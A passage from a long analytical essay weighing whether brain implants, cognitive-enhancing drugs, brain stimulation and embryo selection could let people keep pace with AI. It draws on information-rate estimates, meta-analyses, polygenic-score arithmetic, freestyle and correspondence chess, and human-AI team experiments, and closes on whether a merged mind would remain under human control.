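For Neuralink's 75 words a minute, the same calculation gives 1.25 × 5 × 1, or about 6 bits per second, before any deduction for errors. Ordinary conversation, at around 160 words a minute, comes to about 13 bits per second.

Typing speed may only show how slow fingers are, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks in which hand speed is not the limit. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, a competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes about 65 bits. A champion studies the cube for roughly five and a half seconds, which works out to about 12 bits per second. In memory contests, the best competitors memorise strings of random ones and zeros at about 5 bits per second and the order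 of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18.

The most detailed reply comes from Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, a company that makes high-data-rate implants. His *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts transcribed speech at about 40 bits per second, three times the typing-based estimate for conversation. The estimates probably differ mostly because they make different allowances for how predictable words are. At 160 words a minute, Angle's figure works out to 15 bits per word, close to the 17 or so needed to pick a word at random from a vocabulary of 125,000. At the same 15 bits per word, Neuralink's 75 words a minute would be about 19 bits per second. By either estimate, the implant sends information at less than half the rate of ordinary speech.

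Angle gets a much larger number for the body. He takes 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second, so a simple description of a person's posture needs 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But this calculation treats every joint as if it could jump to any position at any moment, regardless of the others. Real joints move smoothly and together, so most of those bits don't represent separate decisions.

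Angle's better objection is that measuring behaviour undercounts what goes on in a mind. He jokes that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a single yes-or-no question. He also imagines a fairground game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each choice counts as one bit, but that count leaves out recognising the animal in a cluttered scene, aiming, throwing and feeling whether the throw is going well.

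Angle is right that 10 bits per second doesn't measure how much a brain does, but this doesn't make Musk's argument sound. If Hamlet's effort goes into reaching the decision, announcing it faster would save him almost nothing. Angle largely concedes this. He writes that the figures seem to contradict the idea that input and output limit people, and that a 1959 telephone modem running at 100 bits per second could carry everything a person wants to do. His company sells fast connections, so this concession is more credible than his defence of them.

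He still has a good reason to build implants that record a lot of data. An implant may have to record many neurons in detail to recover a short message correctly, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second for its own implant, but it measured this before its human trials began. The figure describes the hardware's capacity, and people would still have to produce information that fast to use all of it.

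### Taking in knowledge, and thinking

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that eyes already give people a fast way to receive information from a computer. A monitor can show a full page in an instant, but a typical adult needs a minute or two to read it. Sending the same words through a brain-computer interface would leave most of that delay in place. Angle agrees that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster.

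Enthusiasts would most like to gain knowledge without reading, which is much harder than sending data. A computer could transfer a Portuguese dictionary to a chip in someone's skull in seconds, but the person would still not speak Portuguese. Knowing a word means connecting it to sounds, situations, grammar and everything else the person knows. The brain stores those connections across a great many neurons, in an arrangement that differs from person to person. A device would have to make the right changes in that particular brain, and scientists are far from understanding how brains store beliefs and skills. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that transferring knowledge this way may be possible one day.

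Devices that write to the brain are at a much earlier stage. In September 2024, the FDA gave Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, a designation that speeds up review, but the company has not announced a date for a human trial. Angle himself thinks spoken descriptions probably help blind people more than an implant that produces a hundred tiny flashes of light. A perfect implant would be wonderful for its users and would let them read a screen as well as sighted people can.

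None of these implants does any thinking for its user. The closest is a feature that lets a participant call up an agent based on Grok, Musk's AI model, without using hands or voice, but Grok does the work, just as it would for a typed request. A 60-word instruction takes about 23 seconds to say, 30 seconds to type very fast, and 48 seconds to enter at Neuralink's reported speed. Even an instant connection would save a healthy user less than half a minute on a job whose results might take an hour to check. People who supervise many agents, as OpenAI's researchers do, lack time to read and judge the results, and a faster way to give orders would only give them more to check.

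An implant that let a person and an AI system work on the same half-formed idea would have to pass on thoughts before they became words and return something the brain could use as its own. That would count as merging in the strict sense. A decoder for attempted movements is not obviously an early version of such an implant.

### Restoring an ability and adding one

Before his implant, Arbaugh controlled a screen with a stick held in his mouth, so an implant that works as well as a mouse is an enormous gain for him, but a healthy programmer can already use a mouse. Similarly, communicating at 75 words a minute could transform life for someone who picks out letters with their eyes, but it would be a step down in speed for most healthy people.

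This difference also explains much of Angle's disagreement with Zheng and Meister, who suggest that most paralysed people could dictate to a computer or direct a robotic body with a few spoken commands, without surgery. Angle answers that people want to control their own actions, and that nobody who can move would permanently hand over their body to an AI copilot. This is a strong argument for giving patients rich, fast implants, but it rests on what acting feels like, which won't help anyone keep a job or supervise an AI system. Angle himself says that if only getting tasks done mattered, the data rates of present implants would already be enough for people to "abandon our bodies".

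The trials also can't show how well an implant would work for a healthy person. In a paralysed participant, the motor cortex sends commands that no longer reach a muscle, so the software can use them freely, but a healthy person's commands are already moving a hand. To gain anything, a healthy person would have to control the implant and the hand at once, or find that the implant alone worked better than the hand.

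Norman may be right that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum, since a device that keeps improving will eventually exceed healthy performance. Cursor control may have just done so. But patients accept brain surgery because it can restore something they have lost, while a healthy volunteer would be taking the same risk for slightly faster cursor control.

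## What drugs, brain stimulation and genetics can add

Healthy people already take prescription stimulants to study, run weak currents through their heads and pay companies to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. These methods try to improve thinking rather than the connection to a computer, so they would be more useful than an implant to people who have to judge what AI systems produce, if the gains were large enough. The gains measured so far are small. The largest gains now on sale come from embryo selection, but they are only predictions, and the children would start work around 2050.

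### Stimulants and modafinil

Healthy people who take drugs to try to improve their thinking mostly use methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. All three affect dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, but nobody knows exactly how they would improve thinking.

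Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of single doses in healthy, rested adults. The studies used many different tests. To put the results on a common scale, the team subtracted the average score on placebo from the average on the drug, then divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

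Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with the largest gains in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. A gain of 0.21 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, that gain would equal about 3 points, and modafinil's just under 2. The studies tested narrower skills than IQ, so these conversions only give a sense of scale.

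Everyday users probably shouldn't expect more than these averages, because Roberts and colleagues used results from the highest dose when a study tried several, and from the time closest to the drug's peak in the blood when it tested people more than once. They also had to leave out 22 papers that didn't report the necessary statistics, and including them could have raised or lowered the averages.

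Defenders of modafinil reply that many of the tests are too easy. Researchers whose 2015 review favoured the drug explain in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015) that healthy people do so well on simple tests that a drug has little room to help. When they took this into account, modafinil's benefits looked stronger and extended to attention, learning and memory. If they are right, the drug should help most on demanding tasks.

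*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested three drugs using the knapsack problem, in which a person sees items with different weights and values and has to find the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. The number of combinations grows so fast as items are added that nobody can check them all, so a good solver has to search systematically. Forty people aged 18 to 35 made four visits, at least a week apart, and took one of the three drugs or a placebo at each, so that everyone tried all four. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which they were taking. At each visit they attempted eight problems, each of them twice.

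People worked harder when they took the drugs, but they didn't do better. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. They found the best combination about as often as on placebo, and the average value of their knapsacks fell very slightly. With all three drugs, each move of an item in or out of the knapsack added less value on average. The drop was as large as if the problems had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The first full knapsack people tried was also more random, which suggests they were searching less systematically.

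People who made better use of their moves than others when on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. This weakens the hope that drugs will help the most capable people keep up with AI. The result needs replication, because the trial was small, tested one dose of each drug and started without a hypothesis about the outcome. Modafinil's effects on time and number of moves were also too small to distinguish from chance. But a separate review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, likewise reports that modafinil seems to help low performers more than high performers, and that it may impair creative and flexible thinking.

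A stimulant could still help someone get through tedious work. Modafinil also does more for people who have missed sleep, according to an earlier review that Roberts and colleagues cite, so it might help an engineer dealing with a misbehaving AI system at four in the morning. The engineer would regain normal performance rather than exceed it. The drugs act quickly but wear off, with methylphenidate peaking after about two hours and modafinil after three and a half. Amphetamine and methylphenidate carry a risk of abuse and are legal only on prescription, according to *The impact of neuroscience on society*. Modafinil has a lower risk but also requires a prescription in many countries.

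### Stimulation through the skull

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak electric current through electrodes on the head, making the brain tissue underneath more excitable. Companies sell headsets for it, and hobbyists build their own. In Mint, Marcello Ienca, a professor of AI ethics and neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich, cites studies in which stimulation from outside the skull slightly improved concentration and memory.

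Even a slight improvement in one ability may impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned numerical material while receiving electrical brain stimulation. Stimulating one brain area made learning easier but left people worse at using the material automatically, and stimulating another area had the opposite effects. Other researchers have found similar trade-offs in mental arithmetic, visual attention and switching between tasks.

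These experiments weaken the case for stimulation as a general enhancement. Someone supervising AI has to learn new things and also use old knowledge fluently, often in the same hour. The experiments don't prove that every gain comes with an equal loss, and a student might gladly accept slower learning today for more fluent recall in an exam. But buyers need to know which skill got worse as well as which improved, so an advertisement that mentions only the improvement is incomplete.

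### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents can then choose to have the embryo with the highest score implanted. The procedure doesn't alter the embryo's DNA, so the couple might have had the same child without it.

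Three numbers determine how much IQ the parents can expect to gain over an embryo picked at random:

expected gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × E(n)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the differences in intelligence between people that the score explains. E(n) is how far the best of n embryos typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It equals the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 for 5 embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 3.24 for 1,000.

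The 2 accounts for the resemblance between siblings. Each child gets a different half of each parent's genes, but siblings show only about half the genetic variance of the whole population. A couple's embryos therefore offer less variation to choose from than ten unrelated people would.

With 10 embryos and a score that explains 10 percent of the differences, so that R² is 0.10:

15 × √0.05 × 1.54 = 15 × 0.224 × 1.54 ≈ 5 points.

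The gain is about 4 points with 5 embryos and about 11 with 1,000, so using 200 times as many embryos only roughly triples it.

An R² of 0.10 is close to what good scores achieve among unrelated people. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at up to 11 percent. But scores also tend to predict less well within families for a reason the 2 in the formula doesn't cover. As Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains, people with similar genes often live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. If a variant is common in prosperous families, a score can count the effects of money and good schools as effects of the variant.

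A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family, so choosing between them on the part of the score that reflects family environment gains nothing. If the score's correlation with intelligence is a quarter weaker among siblings, the expected gain also falls by a quarter, from 5 points to about 4. Companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry is rare in the training data, mostly people without European ancestry.

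### From the 2014 projections to the companies' claims

The best-known early projection was much more optimistic. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. Their figure assumes a genetic score that explains about half of the differences in intelligence, and no existing score comes near that. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

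Later estimates used the genetic scores researchers actually had. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on 2016 and 2017 data, put the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 3 IQ points, with an upper limit of 9 if scores became as accurate as common genetic variants allow. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* also found a gain of about 3 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* later used a large study of siblings to put the upper limit at 6 points instead of 9. For comparison, it notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the results differ by 8 points on average.

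Companies now advertise gains at or above that limit. Heliospect Genomics has claimed more than six IQ points, according to Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*. In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics announced a model that its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents without a score would pick at random, so the gain should be measured against the average embryo, which makes it about 7 points. With five embryos it is about 5.

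Nucleus's arithmetic is sound. If R² is 0.19, the formula gives almost exactly 7 points for ten embryos, and 19 percent is the share of differences between siblings that Nucleus says its score explains. The estimates disagree mainly because they assume different values of R²:

| Estimate for the best of 10 embryos | Gain over the average embryo | R² that gives this gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 11.5 points | 0.50 |
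| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 9 points | about 0.33 |
| *Cell* study, 2019 | about 3 points | about 0.03 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper limit | 6 points | 0.14 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 7 points | 0.19 |

Nucleus gets its 19 percent partly by correcting for the unreliability of the test it used, a reasoning test from the research database UK Biobank. Test results depend partly on luck, so a genetic score predicts them less well than it predicts underlying ability. This standard correction may explain how Nucleus can exceed the limit of 0.14. But it means the 7 points are points of inferred ability, which would show up less clearly in test results.

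A week before the announcement, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog can be right even if choosing the embryo with the top score raises intelligence on average. A score that explains 19 percent of the differences leaves 81 percent to other genes, upbringing and chance, so the embryo with the top score will often not become the cleverest child.

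The formula also assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby, but some embryos are abnormal, don't survive freezing or fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients, the expected gain from the 2016 score dropped to 0.39 and 0.68 points. The gain is proportional to the square root of R², so a score that explained three times as much variance would raise those figures only to about 0.7 and 1.2. Couples with many healthy embryos would gain more, and the advertised numbers apply to them rather than to a typical patient.

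Nobody can yet check these predictions against how the children turn out as adults, because the oldest known children born after this kind of screening were just over five when City News Service's *Super babies?* reported on them. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening with patients, calling it "nascent and unproven". The long-term effects on a child's health are also uncertain, partly because many variants affect several traits.

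The other drawback is the delay. Even if the predictions are right, a child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 will turn 20 in 2047 and 25 in 2052. Kurzweil rejected genetic engineering in 2001 for this reason, and better scores can't shorten the wait. Parents also can't choose again if the result disappoints them.

### More embryos, and edited genes

Much larger gains would require far more embryos than IVF can supply. Several laboratories hope to grow eggs from ordinary cells. Conception, a startup backed by Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. If that worked, couples could choose among hundreds of embryos.

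Laboratories might also repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. They would take cells from the best embryo, turn them into new eggs and sperm, create another set of embryos and choose again. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen rounds could raise a trait by many standard deviations, which would be radical enhancement in Agar's sense, but warns that the method might not be feasible for decades. The child born from the final embryo would still have to grow up, so the benefit would come even later.

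Gene editing changes DNA directly, so in principle it isn't limited to the variants the parents carry. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and he later went to prison for it. He targeted a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Embryo tests can make use of variants that have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with ones that do. Editing those variants would achieve nothing, so an editor would need to know which ones make the difference.

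Each edit would therefore add little and could damage DNA elsewhere. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo testing, a competing method, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Despite his commercial interest, the technical obstacles he describes are real. A person edited as an embryo would take 20 to 25 years to become a working adult, and could pass any editing mistakes on to their children.

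Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Doctors already treat sickle-cell disease by removing a patient's blood stem cells, editing them and putting them back. Brain cells would have to be edited in place, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, as Merge Labs' plans illustrate. Even perfect delivery might do little, because many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is developing. Nobody has shown that editing an adult's genes makes a healthy person more intelligent, so there is no measured gain or realistic date to compare with the progress of AI.

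| Method | Gain in healthy people | Delay before it could matter | Reversible? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 standard deviations on laboratory tests | About 2 hours | Yes, it wears off | Abuse; less systematic work on hard problems |
| Modafinil | 0.12 standard deviations on laboratory tests | About 3.5 hours | Yes, it wears off | Less flexible thinking |
| Dextroamphetamine | None detected | About 3 hours | Yes, it wears off | Abuse; less systematic work on hard problems |
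| tDCS | Slight, on some tasks | Minutes to days | Probably, once stimulation stops | Losses in other mental skills |
| Embryo selection | None measured yet; about 5 points predicted with 10 embryos and R² of 0.10 | 20 to 25 years | No | Unknown effects on the child's health |
| Embryo editing | None shown | 20 to 25 years after the method works | No, and descendants can inherit it | Unintended changes to DNA |
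| Adult gene editing | None shown | Unknown | Probably not | Unintended changes to brain cells |

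## Whether enhanced people could catch up

Today's enhancement methods do little to help healthy people keep pace with AI, but supporters can reply that the methods will improve. Some critics think these improvements won't be enough. They expect AI to advance faster than human bodies can, partly because engineers can redesign a machine much more freely than a living brain. They also doubt that a person joined to a better machine would add anything to it.

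### Twenty years of doublings

A child takes about 20 years, or 240 months, to become a working adult. The length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023, and slightly faster than every seven months over the whole period since 2019. If one of those rates held while the child grew up, the sums would be:

240 ÷ 4 = 60 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^18

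240 ÷ 7 ≈ 34 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 17 billion

The trend is very unlikely to last that long. The longest task horizon METR can measure reliably is 16 hours. After 34 doublings, a 16-hour horizon would exceed 130 million years of full-time work, longer than any task anyone could set. AI companies would presumably run short of money, chips or electricity well before then.

A fairer assumption is that AI progress stops while the child is still young, because of a technical limit, a shortage or a law. We also assume that the horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026, although leading models may already be past that, and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

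| AI stops improving at the end of | Horizon if it doubles every 4 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 128 hours, about 3 working weeks (3 doublings) | 52 hours, just over a working week (1.7 doublings) |
| 2030 | 65,500 hours, about 33 working years (12 doublings) | 1,850 hours, about 11 months (6.9 doublings) |

The child turns 20 in 2047, at least 16 years after AI stopped improving. By then the child has had time to grow up, so catching up depends on how capable AI was when it stopped. In the mildest case, AI can do about a week's work at a stretch, and many people already manage longer projects without enhancement. In the most extreme case, it can do a single task that would take a person most of a career. Embryo selection might add about five IQ points, which would move an average person only to about the 63rd percentile and barely reduce AI's lead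 in that case. Task length is only a rough measure of ability, but the pattern suggests that embryo selection would matter most if AI stopped slightly ahead of people.

The 20-year wait applies only to changes made before birth. Adults could replace an implant or switch drugs every few years. But a shorter wait helps only if each new version improves thinking more than the last, and nobody has measured such a trend in healthy people to compare with the one in AI.

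### The cyborg horse and the pyramid builders

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhancing humans to keep pace with AI to building a cyborg horse to keep pace with cars. They grant that someone could in principle build a cyborg horse that keeps up with the fastest racing car. But they argue that it wouldn't arrive before the car, or at around the same time, even if its builders had started two to twenty years before the first mass-market car. Anyone who can make an engine powerful enough for the horse can put it in a car first, because a car doesn't need a heart, lungs and four legs to keep working around the engine.

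The comparison with horses and cars is persuasive about ability but much weaker about power. Horses had no control over roads or traffic laws, so once cars outran them, they had no other way to influence what happened next. People own the data centres that AI runs on and can, at least for now, switch them off.

Agar (2013), in *Truly Human Enhancement*, asks whether enhancement is the right way to get the results people want. His example, as Danaher (2014) retells it in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, is a pharaoh who needs a pyramid. The pharaoh can pay for drugs that give the workers more strength and stamina, and perhaps for robotic limbs grafted onto their bodies, or he can pay for machines that cut and haul the stone. The machines are the better investment because anything added to a worker's body has to work with that body, which Agar calls the problem of integration with biology.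 A robotic limb has to join living bone and nerve, while a crane needs only controls that a worker can use. Similarly, Merge Labs may have to get new proteins into neurons all over the brain before its device can work as planned, whereas a company can make a better screen without changing its customers' neurons.

Agar thinks ordinary researchers with better machines are more likely to cure cancer than a radically enhanced team. This answers the objection that it would be perverse to give up a cure that an enhanced team could find. Danaher draws the choice as a decision tree and objects to the branches on which nobody ever secures such benefits, because he finds it unrealistic to imagine a future without progress on problems of that kind. If he is right, the choice is which route gets there sooner, and integrating machines with biology mostly adds delay.

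One philosophical objection is that Agar's line between inside and outside the body is arbitrary. According to the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended, a calculator or an encyclopaedia that someone thinks with is part of that person's mind. A forklift and a strength drug would then be two ways of extending the same person. Agar accepts that the thesis may be useful in psychology, but argues that the boundary of the body sometimes matters, as it does to a doctor tracking the spread of a cancer. His engineering point also holds if the thesis is true, since the cheapest way to improve a mind that includes a laptop is probably to buy a better laptop.

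The pyramid example is told from the pharaoh's point of view, though. He wants a pyramid and doesn't care who builds it. The workers may care a great deal, because he needs fewer workers once he has machines. Enhancement is a poor way to move stone, but a worker could still want it to remain useful. It wouldn't achieve that, because even a very strong worker can't compete with a crane.

### What a person adds to a better machine

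Merging with AI is meant to spare people from having to compete with it. In 2017, soon after Musk suggested that people could avoid irrelevance this way, an article in The Conversation questioned what the human brain would contribute. At first, it might handle decisions that depend on context. The article imagines an airport guard with an implant that scans thousands of faces a day. Changing less than 1 percent of an image can make such software mistake a person for a bicycle. Attackers could exploit that weakness, but the guard might not be fooled. However, the software would also have to distinguish the guard's insights from prejudice, and as it improved, there would be less reason to keep the guard involved.

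Chess players have been testing something close to this for more than 20 years. In "freestyle" chess, entrants may use computers as much as they like during a game, and a human-computer team is called a centaur. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* complicates the common claim that centaurs beat both the best players and the best programs. It uses a chess program from 2013 to grade 850 performances by teams in the big freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, along with almost as many by programs playing alone in the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move the grading program preferred, but they did slightly worse than the programs when ranked by the average size of their errors. Many of the programs had somewhat more time to compute, which may explain part of the difference in error size.

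Even at their best, the humans in these teams mostly chose which program to follow when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). They usually didn't add chess judgement of their own. Once programs became strong enough, choosing between them stopped helping. It became useful again when new programs appeared that worked on quite different principles, but by then software could make the choice. Researchers combined up to ten systems, starting from DeepMind's AlphaZero, so that when one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and was more creative on puzzles designed to defeat chess computers.

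Human ideas remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have a lot of time for each move and may use engines (strong chess programs). Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by seeing further ahead than the engines could calculate. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards knew that the resulting endgame was a draw, since Black could block the extra pawn. He moved a rook instead, which led to an endgame he could win, though the engines couldn't calculate far enough ahead to show this.

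Engines based on neural networks ended most of this within about two years. Edwards still won the 32nd world championship, but with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he worked out a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board. Forcing it forward one square took 37 moves. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules, so he tried another approach, and the game still ended in a draw.

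In the next final, 126 of the 136 games were draws. Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten were won only because the former world champion A.S. Dronov died before finishing his games, and that ten players shared the title. Players may still have contributed good ideas that couldn't affect the score, because near-perfect chess probably ends in a draw. But the result no longer depends much on who is using the computer.

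### Experiments with people and AI

Chess is one game with exact rules, and a person might have more to offer in messier work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, the unit used in the drug studies, but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

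The average hides a sharp split. On tasks where the AI was better alone, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI to get on with it. Where the person was better alone, the pair outperformed both by 0.46. One set of experiments shows the contrast well, because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
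| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When a person has the final say, their effect on the result comes entirely from the answers they overrule:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

People's changes to the AI's answers lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 points on the birds. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. If so, human involvement starts to make the joint results worse at about the point when the AI becomes better than people, which is when enhancement is supposed to help.

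Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found nearly the same pattern for generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. They analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied very widely between experiments in both analyses, so their averages are not a reliable guide to any particular job.

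Some of the loss may come from poor organisation. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, those pairs did better than either alone, but the result could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was correlated with better joint performance, though it may not have been the cause. Whoever divides the work also has to know which parts people do better.

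These experiments tested people sitting at computers, so a true merge might work differently. But their results don't suggest that a slow connection between person and AI was the problem. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or explaining its answer made no clear difference to the pair's performance. The 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but it didn't report that they helped pairs beat the AI. People needed to get better at recognizing when the AI was wrong. Greater intelligence might help with that, especially on tasks where the person is only slightly behind.

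### Ways people might still catch up

AI could transform the science of enhancement. It might identify the genetic variants that affect intelligence, design better reporter proteins or find ways to deliver them through the brain. It would then be unfair to compare AI's rapid progress with the enhancement methods of 2026. However, new treatments still need trials in people, and enhanced children would still take years to grow up. Neuralink's speech trial, for example, includes 12 months of monitoring for harm. AI developers can often test an idea on a computer straight away. *If Anyone Builds It* warns in a footnote that if scientists began to work out how brains store thoughts and experiences, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before biologists could finish the research. While AI keeps improving, faster enhancement research doesn't secure any of the four goals. If AI stopped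 improving, that research could help people stay employable and understand AI systems, because the level they had to reach would no longer rise.

Supporters of merging have a better answer to the doubling calculation. They argue that a merged person wouldn't have to race the machine, because each improvement in the machine would also improve the person. In Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines everyone directing the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred people, then a thousand. How much people achieved would depend on the quality and number of their goals, and on old advantages such as charisma and connections, rather than on their technical skills. He thinks a closer link could also make the AI more capable, because people use so much knowledge that they can't write down. A system that could read the half-formed connections in someone's mind might write the essay they wanted before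 they could describe it.

An implant that let people inherit an AI's abilities would do a lot for their agency but less for their employment. Correspondence chess players inherit each improvement in their engines as soon as they install it, but so do their opponents, which is why nobody wins. Tacit knowledge may not protect people's jobs for long either, because a system that learned it through an implant might no longer need the person it came from. Anyone with a keyboard can also switch to the latest model, so an implant has to offer something a keyboard doesn't. Inheriting the AI's abilities also doesn't settle whose goals the combined system pursues.

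Brains may also keep some advantages. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds became better still with its help. Across the 2024 experiments, pairs of people and AI did relatively better at creating things than at choosing between fixed options, although the gain from working together on creative tasks could have been due to chance. Advantages like these can protect jobs and, for a time, keep people as the source of important ideas. It is hard to predict how long the advantages will last. Edwards saw further than the engines for years, then lost most of his advantage in about two years. Abilities that ordinary brains already have are a reason to use people well. Enhancement is worth its risks here only if it extends these advantages or makes them last.

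The most promising reply is that people may not need to equal AI. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a flat "No" to the question of whether enhancement could let humans keep pace, but says that humanity should pursue it anyway. Smarter people might help find a way out of the danger, even if they could never compete with a superintelligence. Someone who works out how to make AI safe doesn't have to stay ahead of it afterwards. This reply supports two of the goals, understanding AI and controlling it.

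The experiments on human-AI pairs are weaker evidence against human control than they first appear, because they scored performance on measures the researchers had chosen. People want control partly in case a machine is competently pursuing the wrong aim. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 analysis that comparing the pair with a person alone makes sense when an AI system doesn't share human values. An overseer who sometimes makes a good answer worse may be worth having if they also stop a disastrous one.

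Overseers still have to recognise the disaster, and enhancement has to help them in time. Embryo selection can't do that before the late 2040s, and today's fast-acting drugs seem to do little for the most capable people, who are presumably the ones working on AI safety.

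## Who would be in charge of a merged mind

Some supporters of merging think a merged AI would hardly need overseers, because it would have the same goals as its human half. Strad, a recent graduate who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that if AI becomes part of us, its motives will be tied to ours more strongly than if programmers had tried to build them in. Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give people full control of it, but doesn't answer.

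### Three ways an implant might help

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Brain implants might help by making these researchers more capable, by merging people with AI systems, or by supplying better data about what people value. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav collected arguments about all three possibilities. Doing so raised niplav's estimate of the value of implant research by a factor of perhaps 1.5, but niplav still thought other safety work was more promising.

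A researcher with a brain implant might look up facts mid-conversation or hold 11 items in mind instead of seven. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests linking researchers' brains so they can share the context behind an idea. But companies racing to build more powerful AI could buy the same implants. Many of their staff are already very intelligent, so niplav expects no net gain in safety unless implants also make people wiser or the maker supplies only safety researchers. A maker with investors to repay would find it hard to turn away AI companies, and Musk, whose company Neuralink makes implants, also runs an AI company.

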